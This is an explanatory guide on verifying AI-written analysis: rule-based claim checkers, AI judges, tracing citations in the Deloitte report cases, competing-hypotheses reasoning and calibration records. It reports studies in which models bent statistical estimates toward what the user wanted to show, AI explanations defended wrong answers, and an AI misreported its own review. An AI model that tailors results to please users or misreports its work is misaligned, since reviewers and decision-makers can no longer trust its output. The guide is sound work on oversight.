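Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses fixed rules and no AI model:

1. It takes each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, along with the surrounding words or the labels of its table row and column.
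2. It looks through the agent's result files for values that round to that number.
3. It scores how many words the number's surroundings share with the label of each matching value. Long, general labels score lower, since they overlap with almost anything.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers placed in the same sentence. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
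5. It certifies the claim only if the real number scores above a set threshold and beats every decoy.

For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The checker certified the claim because it found 0.87487 in a file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and no decoy scored as high. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the claim.

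The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and human labellers agreed that 78 of those 85, or 92%, came from the right source. The sample overrepresents certified results by design, and the checker would certify about 23% of all the results in the papers.

A person has to check the other 77%, because a missing certificate is weak evidence that a claim is wrong. In the two samples, 57% and 72% of the uncertified claims were traceable, so deleting every uncertified claim would remove more good claims than bad ones. Often the checker had found the right entry, but the sentence contained so many numbers that the words matched poorly.

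The checker ignores whole numbers, so it would miss a paper that reports ten runs when the agent did nine, which is one of the faults the AI judge found. It also doesn't assess the quality of the experiment. And it needs machine-readable result files, which an AI agent produces when it runs an analysis but not when it summarises a field report.

### What a certificate is worth

The value of 92% precision depends on how many claims were right to begin with. In these papers, only about 69% to 77% of the reported results were traceable, so a certified claim was roughly a third as likely to be wrong as a claim in general. In the 80-claim report, 95% of the claims are right before anyone checks them. If a tool's certified claims were right only 92% of the time there, a reviewer who skipped them would be skipping claims that were more likely to be wrong than the rest.

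Precision varies between drafts, so a team can't assume the 92% will hold for another one. It should ask what share of correct claims and what share of wrong claims the tool certifies. Suppose a tool certifies 40% of the correct claims in the 80-claim report and 10% of the wrong ones. It certifies about 31 claims, which contain 0.4 errors on average. The reviewer checks the other 49 and catches 70% of the 3.6 errors among them. About 1.5 errors escape in total, compared with 1.2 after a full check and 2.3 if the reviewer had checked 49 claims chosen at random.

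If the tool also certified 40% of the wrong claims, relying on its certificates would be no better than skipping 40% of the claims at random. Finding out whether it does requires people to check a sample of the certified claims, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did.

### AI verifiers and AI judges

A language model can also check claims, but it accepts far more of them than the rule-based checker. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human labellers had seen. It accepted 95% of the traceable claims but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The rule-based checker accepted only seven of the 53 unsupported claims. On claims that the researchers had not used to tune any of the methods, combining the two worked better than using either alone. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using the model to sort the claims that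 the checker does not certify, then having a person review them and give the final verdict.

AI verifiers can help people who have already formed a view. Experts in the *DeepFact* study first judged claims alone, then saw an AI verifier's verdicts and evidence and could change their answers. Accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to about 80% after one round, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger verifiers. A second look alone does not seem to explain the improvement, because experts never corrected their mistakes on claims that the first verifier had also got wrong. The study did not test showing people the AI's verdict first, which is how a busy reviewer would probably use it.

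The best verifier in that study ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and cost about $1.16 per claim, or roughly $93 for an 80-claim report. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy from 83% to 76%.

A claim that an AI judge flags as false is worth checking, but the flag doesn't prove an error. *NewsBench* (2026), which tested an AI judge on news reporting, found it much more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false. But when a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had called false and experts had called true, the AI was right or had found a real ambiguity in 60% of them. The experts also often disagreed with each other.

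Verdicts on whole papers depend heavily on which AI gives them. The official judge in *Into the Unknown* was GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria, although the software around the model was different. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed six. Each judge mostly gave the same verdicts when it repeated the grading, so running one judge twice would not have revealed the disagreement. Nobody determined which judge was right.

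GPT-6 Astra had also graded its own papers, which received the best scores. This could reflect favouritism, though Claude also rated the papers by OpenAI's models as the cleanest group.

An AI judge may also examine very few claims. The official judge had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers. It rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers highly, but the rule-based checker could certify only 14% of their numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect, but haven't confirmed, that the headline figures were right and many of the others were hard to trace. Before relying on an AI judge's "pass", a reviewer should ask how many claims it examined.

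A second model may help find errors, but the evidence is limited. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. One review by the model that wrote them plus one by a different model found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 43%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song worked alone and could not verify some of the session records.

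### Dividing cases between AI and people

The filters above handle the easy claims and leave the rest for people to check. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a similar division in a fact-checking experiment. Members of the public saw single statements based on Wikipedia and estimated how likely each was to be true. They could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, without web access, gave its own probability for each statement. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities using statements with known answers, so that about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true.

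In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers used the results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested five of them on new participants. For comparison, the table also shows how accurate the AI was on its own.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
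| People, with a simpler three-level AI signal | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where it is confident, people without its estimate elsewhere | 74.7% |
| AI where it is confident, people with its estimate elsewhere | 74.9% |

Here "confident" meant that the AI put the chance of a claim being true below roughly a third or above roughly two-thirds. Dividing the cases worked better than having people review every case with the AI's help. Once the researchers had divided them, showing people the AI's estimate made no measurable difference.

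When the AI was confident, human review made the results less accurate than the AI's answers alone, because people trusted their own research too much and overruled the AI too often. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. On statements where the AI was completely unsure, people were right about 62% of the time, while the AI could only have guessed.

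GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so in 2026 Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol. With web access, Sol alone got 86.4% of the statements right. The best division of work would raise this only to 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of the cases, down from 45% with GPT-4o. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83%. The 86.7% and 83% figures are predictions that combine Sol's answers with how people behaved in 2024, and people might trust a better model more. Some of Sol's apparent errors were faults in the answer key.

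The experiment supports giving reviewers fewer claims and choosing the ones where they can add something, but it does not show that analysts can skip whatever an AI states confidently. The participants were not professionals, and they spent less than a minute per statement on average. The AI's probabilities were reliable only because the researchers had corrected them, and a phrase such as "high confidence" in an AI-written draft has not been corrected in this way. Before using such phrases to decide what to skip, a team would have to test whether the tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right, using claims from the team's own work whose answers are already known.

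The experiment also counted every mistake equally, which an analyst can't do. If the whole valuation depends on the net debt figure, it is worth spending four minutes checking it against the company's accounts, even if the AI's confidence in it is 97%.

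## Tracing facts and figures to their sources

Four minutes is enough to check a net debt figure only if the reviewer knows what to look for once the accounts are open.

### Checking one claim

Suppose an AI-written draft contains the sentence "Youth unemployment fell 3% in 2025, according to the national labour survey." (The sentence and the survey are invented.) A reviewer can check it in five steps:

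1. Find the cited document. Look it up on the publisher's website, in a library catalogue or in a case-law database, since a link supplied by AI may lead nowhere or to something else. If the document only repeats another source, go on to that source.
2. Confirm that it exists as cited. Compare the author, title, year and publisher in the citation with those on the document itself.
3. Find the passage. Go to the page or paragraph given, or search for the claim's key words and then for synonyms.
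4. Compare the claim with the passage in scope, date, unit and wording.
5. Look for what the passage omits. Read the paragraphs around it, the notes under the table and any section on limitations.

In the example, the survey exists and has a passage on youth unemployment, but the comparison goes badly.

| | Draft | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Young people in the whole country | Urban residents aged 15 to 24 |
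| Date | 2025 | The year to March 2025 |
| Unit | 3% | 3 percentage points, from 18% to 15% |
| Wording | "fell" | "is estimated to have fallen" |

A drop from 18% to 15% is a fall of 3 percentage points, or about 17%, not 3%. Two pages later, the survey reports that many young people had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. A reviewer who read only the passage with the figures would correct the number but leave the draft's positive conclusion unchanged.

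Few published references are invented, but the share is rising. According to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*, a Lancet study found fabricated references in about 57 of every 10,000 biomedical papers, a twelvefold increase since 2023. Single documents can be far worse. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found that 16 of the 27 citations in a report by the consultancy EY Canada were to sources that don't exist. EY withdrew the report, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.

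Spot checks can easily miss incorrect references. Researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes among the 492 in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. Someone who looked up 20 of the 492 at random would have had about a one in three chance of finding nothing wrong. Looking up a title usually takes a minute or two, so it makes sense to do it for every reference, even when there is time to read only a few of the sources.

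If a reviewer can't find a document, it may still exist but be out of print or behind a paywall. The person who submitted the draft should then supply a copy, or the claim should be removed.

AI can invent details when summarizing a real document, so confirming that the document exists isn't enough. Anna Tiomina, a finance consultant, compared an AI summary of a vendor's contract with the contract before sending it to the lawyers, and found that the AI had added a plausible clause. The example comes from *How to Catch AI Errors Before They Become Business Problems* (2026), a collection of accounts from members of the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP).

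### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered the final report on 4 July 2025, for a fee of A$440,000. In August academics and a journalist began finding references in it to works that did not exist.

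Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. At the end of the project, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform for two publishing tasks: completing and formatting the citations, and shortening a summary of a court case. For the citations, they gave the AI the full source list and the drafts. People reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors.

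The client had also looked at the footnotes. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems three days before delivery, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. Whoever compiled the list got as far as footnote 138 but was checking whether the links opened, without checking whether the cited works existed.

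Each of the main errors would have failed one of the five steps.

| In the report | What was wrong | Step that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, cited in six footnotes | The book does not exist | Confirm that it exists |
| An article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney | The article is real but has a different title | Confirm that it exists as cited |
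| A case number for the Amato court case | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case | Find the document |
| A judge's words, quoted from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the Amato orders | The orders have no such paragraphs and no such words | Find the passage |

Carney's article may also contradict the position Deloitte cited it for, as the journalist's enquiry suggested. Deloitte called that reading misguided, and settling the matter would require reading the article.

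Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, knew the field well enough to notice the book without a checking procedure. Rudge told the Associated Press that it had to be "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", in a story Castanet published as *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. A reviewer who doesn't know the field has to check a library catalogue. Looking up all 141 footnotes would have taken about seven hours at three minutes each.

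According to Deloitte, the errors came in during formatting, so even a perfect check before then would have missed them. References therefore need another check after AI last edits them, even if it only changes their formatting.

The department then checked the references itself and marked 46 of about 140 entries in the final report for review. Many of the faults were small, such as a wrong year or a missing co-author. But its log records only whether each source exists and whether the details are right, not whether the source supports the claim. The department also missed an error when it accepted one work as both a book chapter and a journal article.

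The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. In October 2025 Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). The department published a corrected report that month and replaced it with another in February 2026, according to the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

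Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. Rudge doubts this, because the corrected version sometimes replaced one fake reference with five or more. This suggests that the original claim did not rest on any particular source, Rudge argues in Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. Deloitte's list of corrections gives the argument some support. Deloitte replaced six citations of the nonexistent book, each to specific pages, with citations of the same real chapter, without page numbers. That doesn't prove the claims were unfounded, but a reviewer should trace a corrected citation as carefully as a new one.

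Deloitte disclosed in the corrected report that it had used AI, with the department's approval, to help analyse computer code. Jacobs, in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*, therefore blamed that tool for the false references. Deloitte said in its letter that they came from the separate formatting work, so anyone who relied on the disclosure would have suspected the wrong use of AI.

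### Additional checks for figures

A figure has to pass the same five steps, and then some more:

- Recalculate it from the raw data, not from the draft's own subtotals.
- Check the period it covers, including when the company's financial year ends.
- Check the currency and the scale, such as thousands or millions.
- Check the definition, for example whether "profit" means before or after tax.
- Read the row and column labels to make sure the number belongs to the company, country or experiment named.

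Analysts can find some errors by redoing the arithmetic. In 2026 Deloitte produced a study for Western Australia on merging three universities. For one option, it listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but gave the total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. For another, it listed A$396 million and A$116 million but gave the total as A$823 million instead of A$512 million. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, also mentions invented references. Deloitte had used AI to gather research, summarise and proofread, but nobody has shown that AI did the sums.

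When a total doesn't add up, the reviewer has to go back to the cost model to find out whether the total or one of its parts is wrong. In this case outsiders found the errors and the government ordered a new version, according to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026). Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* reports that the state later suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months and demanded that it repay its A$166,000 fee.

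It's better not to leave the recalculation to the AI that made the figure. One finance professional told AFP that AI had applied a validation rule wrongly across a spreadsheet and then missed the mistake when asked to review its work.

Press coverage of Deloitte's 2025 refund contained currency and definition errors. The firm's whole fee was A$440,000, or about US$290,000. iAfrica reported that Deloitte refunded "$290,000 out of the $440,000", which treats the same fee in two currencies as two different amounts. Raconteur gave the refund as A$440,000, which was the whole fee. The finance department told a Senate hearing that the refund was A$97,587, or 22% of the fee, according to a Greens party press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Both wrong refund figures are correct amounts for the fee, so a search would seem to confirm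 them, as it did for the misattributed numbers in the AI-written research papers.

An error in the period can be just as hard to see. Suppose an AI-written report on a retailer, invented here, contains this sentence: "In fiscal 2025 the company made an operating profit of $318 million on revenue of $5.3 billion, a margin of 6.0%." The company's annual report has these figures:

| | Year ended 1 February 2025 | Year ended 31 January 2026 |
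|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Operating profit | $318 million | $265 million |

This retailer names its financial year after the calendar year in which it starts, so fiscal 2025 is the year that ended in January 2026. The draft's revenue figure is right, but its profit figure comes from the column with "2025" in its heading, which covers fiscal 2024.

An analyst could make two reasonable checks and still miss the error. A search for "318" finds the number in the right document, next to the label "operating profit". Recalculating the margin also works, because 318 divided by 5,300 is 6.0%. To see the problem, the analyst has to read the date above the column and know how the company names its years.

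The error also changes the advice. Suppose the analyst values the business at 12 times operating profit, subtracts $600 million of debt and divides by 100 million shares. The wrong profit figure gives a value of $32.16 per share and the right one gives $25.80, so at a market price of $29 the share looks cheap when it is expensive. The draft also misses the main news, which is that profit fell by 17% while revenue grew. After finding the error, the reviewer should recheck everything calculated from that profit figure.

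### How much of the source to read

Opening every document in full is slow, so many AI tools offer shortcuts such as a few relevant passages or an explanation of why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested both shortcuts in an experiment published in March.

The researchers recruited 162 members of the US public and divided them into three groups of 54. Each person read AI-extracted answers to five questions about each of three news articles on conservation research, and marked every answer correct or incorrect. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as where a study took place, to ones that required a list or a summary, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones, which they used for about 30% of the answers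 shown.

One group could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer. The last group saw an explanation written by AI and could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
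| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance. But about 70% of the answers were correct, so a group that accepted 86.5% of them must have let many wrong ones through. The last two rows, which follow from the published averages, show how many. If *a* is the share of correct answers that people accept and *d* is the catch rate, then:

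- accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*
- acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting one from the other gives *d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the AI explanations this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%. People with explanations accepted nearly every correct answer, which hid their poor catch rate in the overall score. In an 80-claim report with four errors, these rates would let through about 2.4 errors with explanations and 1.1 with the full article. The explanations would save 27 minutes. (People may well behave differently when only 5% of claims are wrong.)

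Part of the reason is how the researchers produced the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Sometimes it objected anyway. More often, presumably, participants read a confident defence of a wrong answer and had no article to compare it with. They weren't verifying the answers in the usual sense, since everything they saw had come through an AI.

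Irons and colleagues offer a more general account, drawn from earlier research on automation. Passages save the reviewer from searching but leave the judgement to them. An explanation also recommends a verdict, so the reviewer thinks less about the evidence. The participants did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the passages or the article, but they did put more trust in the AI that had written the answers. The experiment didn't test this account directly. An explanation that argued both for and against an answer might do better.

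All three groups were about equally accurate on the simple questions. Passages are therefore a good compromise for checking a place, a date or a single figure, because they cut the time by more than a quarter and still show the reviewer the source's own words. However, people given passages rejected more correct answers, perhaps out of caution when three paragraphs didn't settle the question.

Lists and summaries were harder for everyone. On these, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than those with AI explanations and somewhat more accurate than those with passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. There is good reason to expect a real difference, because a summary may draw on ten paragraphs, and three paragraphs can't confirm all of it. The software also chose paragraphs that resembled the answer, so it was unlikely to find something important that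 the answer had left out. A reviewer checking a summary for omissions therefore needs the whole document.

None of the participants took part as a professional analyst, and the articles were written for general readers. Someone who extracts data for a living might catch more errors and be harder to persuade. But the researchers also excluded responses from people who had not opened the evidence, so the results don't cover the office reviewers who will skip that step.

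### Checking extracted data on a sample

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to list the information sources, topics and analytical methods in each of the stockbrokers' research reports they studied for *Generative AI for Analysts*. They then checked a sample of the extracted data.

They drew 200 random segments of text, but the model failed to respond to two, leaving 198. Two students familiar with such reports separately compared each segment with the model's output. They judged whether the output was completely correct and counted the wrong and missing items. To count missing items, a rater has to read the original text as well as the model's list.

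One student found 157 segments completely correct and the other 182. They agreed on 145, or 73%. A single mistake was enough to fail a segment, and segments contained eight items on average, so the rates for individual items are more useful. Where the students' counts differed, Xue and colleagues used the higher one.

| | Sources | Topics | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items the model listed | 784 | 670 | 126 |
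| Incorrect | 10 | 48 | 6 |
| Missing | 12 | 24 | 5 |
| Incorrect or missing | 2.81% | 10.75% | 8.73% |

A combined error rate of about 7% would have hidden that topics were nearly four times as error-prone as sources. Someone using this data could rely on the list of sources and treat the topics with more caution.

The students' disagreements show why a second rater is useful. The two students gave different verdicts on 49 segments, and both found fault with only four. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about three faulty segments by chance. Xue and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases, such as whether the effect of COVID on a company is a topic about the company or about the economy. That is plausible, but it also means that either student alone would have given a misleadingly precise error rate. A team doing the same should write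 rules for such cases before it starts and have a third person settle the remaining disagreements.

The students worked independently of each other but could see the AI's output, so this is a weaker check than the double extraction Cochrane requires.

Xue and colleagues also tested whether the model did worse on some reports than on others. Errors concentrated in one group can create a false difference between groups, while evenly spread errors mostly make real differences harder to see. The model got 72% of segments completely right in reports that cited the data platform under study and 74% in the rest, which suggests that errors weren't concentrated in either group. The share of segments it got completely right rose from 71% in 2023 to 78% in 2024. That could be chance, but 198 segments are too few to rule out a real change of that size, so a team that plans to compare two years should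 draw a larger sample from each.

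## Testing the reasoning and the stated confidence

A reviewer can trace every fact in a draft to its source and still approve a wrong conclusion. The facts may fit another explanation equally well, or the draft may omit a fact that counts against the conclusion.

In an invented example, policymakers ask in early September whether the country of Norvia will try to seize the neighbouring island of Tarn within 30 days. The answer in an AI-written draft is that it very probably will, with an 85% chance, for four reasons: fourteen landing ships are in Port Sel, up from four in July; the navy has cancelled leave until October; fuel deliveries to the port have doubled; and state television has called Tarn stolen land every night this week. The reviewer has checked all four against the original reports and found no errors.

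### Separating evidence from assumption

The reviewer first marks which statements come from a source and which the draft adds. Sources report the ships, the leave, the fuel and the broadcasts. The draft also relies on two unstated assumptions that no source reports: that the ships are there to carry troops to Tarn, and that so many ships are unusual for September.

Assumptions are harder to spot when they are part of a description. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, gives the example of a surveillance team that sees a suspected spy drive through stop lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. A summary that the suspect drove "evasively" adds a motive the team did not observe, and the suspect may just be a bad driver.

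The reviewer next looks for the assumption that would overturn the conclusion if it were false. The US intelligence standards call this a linchpin and require analysts to state it. The reviewer can find it by supposing that each assumption in turn is false and checking how much of the argument remains. If the television campaign doesn't reflect the government's plans, the ships still need explaining, but if the ships gather every September, most of the case for an attack disappears.

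The draft compares September only with July, which can't establish whether its conclusion is right. The reviewer looks up earlier years and finds that 12 to 15 landing ships were in the port for an annual exercise in each of the last nine Septembers. This check tests the conclusion better than confirming all four facts does.

### Comparing rival explanations

Reviewers should write down their own explanations before reading any in the draft, because once they have read those, they can easily fail to look for others. Here the reviewer writes down three: Norvia plans to seize Tarn, the navy is holding its annual exercise, or the government wants to pressure Tarn in talks about fishing rights.

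For each explanation, the reviewer asks what other evidence should be visible if it were true. For example, a country about to land troops would normally prepare for casualties, so the reviewer searches the available reports for medical preparations. The reviewer finds that the navy's only hospital ship is in dry dock until November, which the draft left out.

The reviewer then compares each piece of evidence with every explanation, a method intelligence analysts call analysis of competing hypotheses. In the numerical version below, the first row gives the probability of each explanation before this month's evidence. The next three rows, one for each piece of evidence, show how likely that evidence would be if each explanation were true. All the figures are the reviewer's estimates.

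| | Seizure | Annual exercise | Pressure in the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Ships, leave and fuel | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Nightly broadcasts | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Hospital ship in dry dock | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Product of the four rows | 0.0144 | 0.1008 | 0.0768 |
| Final probability | 7.5% | 52.5% | 40% |

Each final probability is its column's product divided by 0.192, the sum of all three products. The calculation assumes exactly one of the explanations is right. The ships, leave and fuel share a row because a navy that gathers ships also needs crews and fuel. Counting them separately would count much the same evidence three times.

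The ships are the most striking evidence in the draft, but they are just as likely in an exercise as in an attack, so they don't help to tell the two apart. Taken together, the evidence lowers the chance of a seizure from 10% to 7.5%. To reach the draft's 85% with the same estimates, the reviewer would need to have believed that a seizure was almost 89% likely before looking at the evidence.

The final figures are only as good as the estimates. If a colleague thinks Norvia might well attack without a hospital ship and raises that estimate from 20% to 50%, the chance of a seizure rises to about 17%, which is still far below 85%. The two now know that they disagree about how likely Norvia is to attack without a hospital ship.

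### Repeating the question in different words

An AI tool's conclusion can also depend on how the analyst phrased the request. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this on fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They used artificial price data so that they knew the right answer. The data covered 50 hospitals, 18 of which took part in a merger. In the merged hospitals, prices gradually rose by 7% to 10% in three of the six departments and were unaffected in the other three, so the average effect across all departments was about 4.2% by the end. A competent analysis averaging over the whole period after the merger would find about 2%, because it would include months before prices had fully risen.

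Each model received the same data with one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that" and named a result, either that hospitals raise prices or that they do not. Allen and Peterson ran each combination 30 times, or 15 for Google's models, which cost more to run. They then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses. GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions without being told which model or request had produced them, and its results closely matched those of a research assistant who coded 46 responses by hand.

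Asking the best-performing models for a price rise generally increased their estimates, and asking for no rise pushed the estimates towards zero. The shift towards zero was especially strong in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the newest models tested.

The wording of the request sometimes changed the method too. Models were generally most likely to adjust for permanent differences between hospitals when the request was neutral. Few allowed for the gradual rise in prices. Those that did were mostly leading models that had been asked to show a rise, and this adjustment makes that rise look larger. The adjustment is correct here, so a reviewer who sees only the finished analysis would have no reason to object to it.

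To measure how easily a user could sway a model, Allen and Peterson calculated the percentage by which its estimate fell when the user wanted to show no rise. For example, an estimate of 2% under the neutral wording and 0.5% under the slanted wording would be a 75% drop. The models that were most accurate under the neutral wording often had the largest drops.

Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can analyse the data in a greater number of defensible ways has more ways to reach the answer the user wants. It may also be better at working out what that answer is, and training on human ratings may have rewarded it for pleasing people. They did not test any of these explanations.

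The percentage drop is an unstable measure when the neutral estimate is close to zero. Zero is the right answer for three of the six departments, so this problem affects accurate models most. But the overall estimates and a separate score for the quality of the analysis also changed, so the formula probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

One could also object that "I want to show" asks for one side of the argument, and that the models did as they were told. Allen and Peterson answer that a model can present its findings sympathetically without changing the numbers. Their answer is convincing for work that will be reviewed, because the reviewer usually sees the numbers but not the request.

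The study covers one kind of statistical task, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. A team should therefore test the tool it uses now. In the Tarn case, the reviewer gives the tool the same reports in a fresh session each time and runs each wording five times, since answers also vary by chance. Suppose these are the results:

| Request | Typical answer | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
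| "How likely is Norvia to try to seize Tarn within 30 days?" | 40% | 30–45% |
| "I want to show that Norvia is about to seize Tarn." | 85% | 80–90% |
| "I want to show that Norvia is not about to seize Tarn." | 10% | 5–15% |

Changing the wording shifts the answer much more than random variation does. The reviewer then asks the analyst for the original prompt, which was "Draft a warning that Norvia is preparing to seize Tarn." The 85% figure therefore came at least as much from the request as from the evidence.

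The neutral answer of 40% may also be wrong. All three requests used the same reports, and if none mentions the annual exercise, the tool may overlook it every time. A conclusion that stays the same under every change of wording can still depend on the choice of method. Allen and Peterson cite a study in which 29 teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. The teams' estimates of the effect ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no effect. When a draft relies on statistics, the reviewer should therefore also ask whether another reasonable method gives a similar result.

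### What has changed since 2024

In June 2024, McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, considered whether generative AI could meet two of the nine intelligence standards, those on separating information from judgement and on assessing alternatives. McMahon argued that to meet them, a tool would have to cite its documents, mark what it takes directly from them, keep its assumptions consistent and revise those assumptions when new information arrives. It would also have to explain why each alternative was less convincing than the main judgement.

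McMahon thought AI tools might well be able to do this and recommended an experiment, but reported no test results. The assessment is therefore a list of requirements from mid-2024, not evidence of what AI can or can't do now.

Today's models can easily produce a draft with citations, labelled assumptions and a section on alternatives. In OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, an executive at the legal AI company Harvey said that GPT-6 Astra "surfaces unsupported assumptions". A launch announcement is weak evidence, but the ability is plausible. Good analysis may still be harder to produce. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a system that used language models to follow world events on X. The system showed weaknesses in producing analysis and handling adversarial content.

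McMahon wanted Directive 203 to state that analysts who use AI must rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning. Directive 505, from 2025, now covers part of this by holding staff accountable.

Allen and Peterson's results point to a problem that McMahon's list doesn't cover. A model can label its assumptions and discuss alternatives even when it reached its conclusion because the user asked for it. McMahon wanted analysts to be able to recreate a tool's findings, but repeating a slanted request would probably produce the same slanted findings.

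### Checking stated confidence

A forecaster is calibrated if events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. Suppose the team in the Tarn case has kept one for its AI tool:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 85% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

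The tool is well calibrated at 30% and 60% but overconfident at 85%. The team should treat its 85% forecasts as closer to 60%, at least for questions like those in the record. A record of election forecasts, for example, would be little help in judging the tool's forecasts of naval attacks.

The team needs a fair number of forecasts to see this. If only ten forecasts were made at 85% and seven came true, the tool could still be well calibrated, because a well-calibrated tool would get seven or fewer right about 18% of the time. A single outcome is even weaker evidence. If Norvia doesn't attack, that is consistent with both the draft's 85% and the reviewer's 7.5%.

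Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 60% of all events in the record happened, a tool that answered "60%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the team couldn't use its forecasts to decide which events to worry about.

Stated confidence can also be informative without being calibrated. *VIALS* (2026), a test of how well models interpret images from the life sciences, had them rate their confidence from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the answer was likely correct. Seven of the nine models compared gave enough ratings below 4 to show whether higher confidence went with higher accuracy. Their answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest, but even the best model got only 30% of those answers right. Such ratings can still help a reviewer decide which answers to check first.

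### How often models guess

Many drafts include no probability at all, just a plain statement of fact. How much that statement is worth depends partly on whether the model would have admitted to not knowing. One measure of this comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent testing firm's benchmark of factual recall in fields such as business, law and health. It has 3,000 questions, and its "hallucination rate" is:

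**Incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)**

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right, not the share of its answers that were wrong. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20 has a rate of 50%, although it got only 20% of the questions wrong.

In late 2026 the rate varied widely among leading models. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

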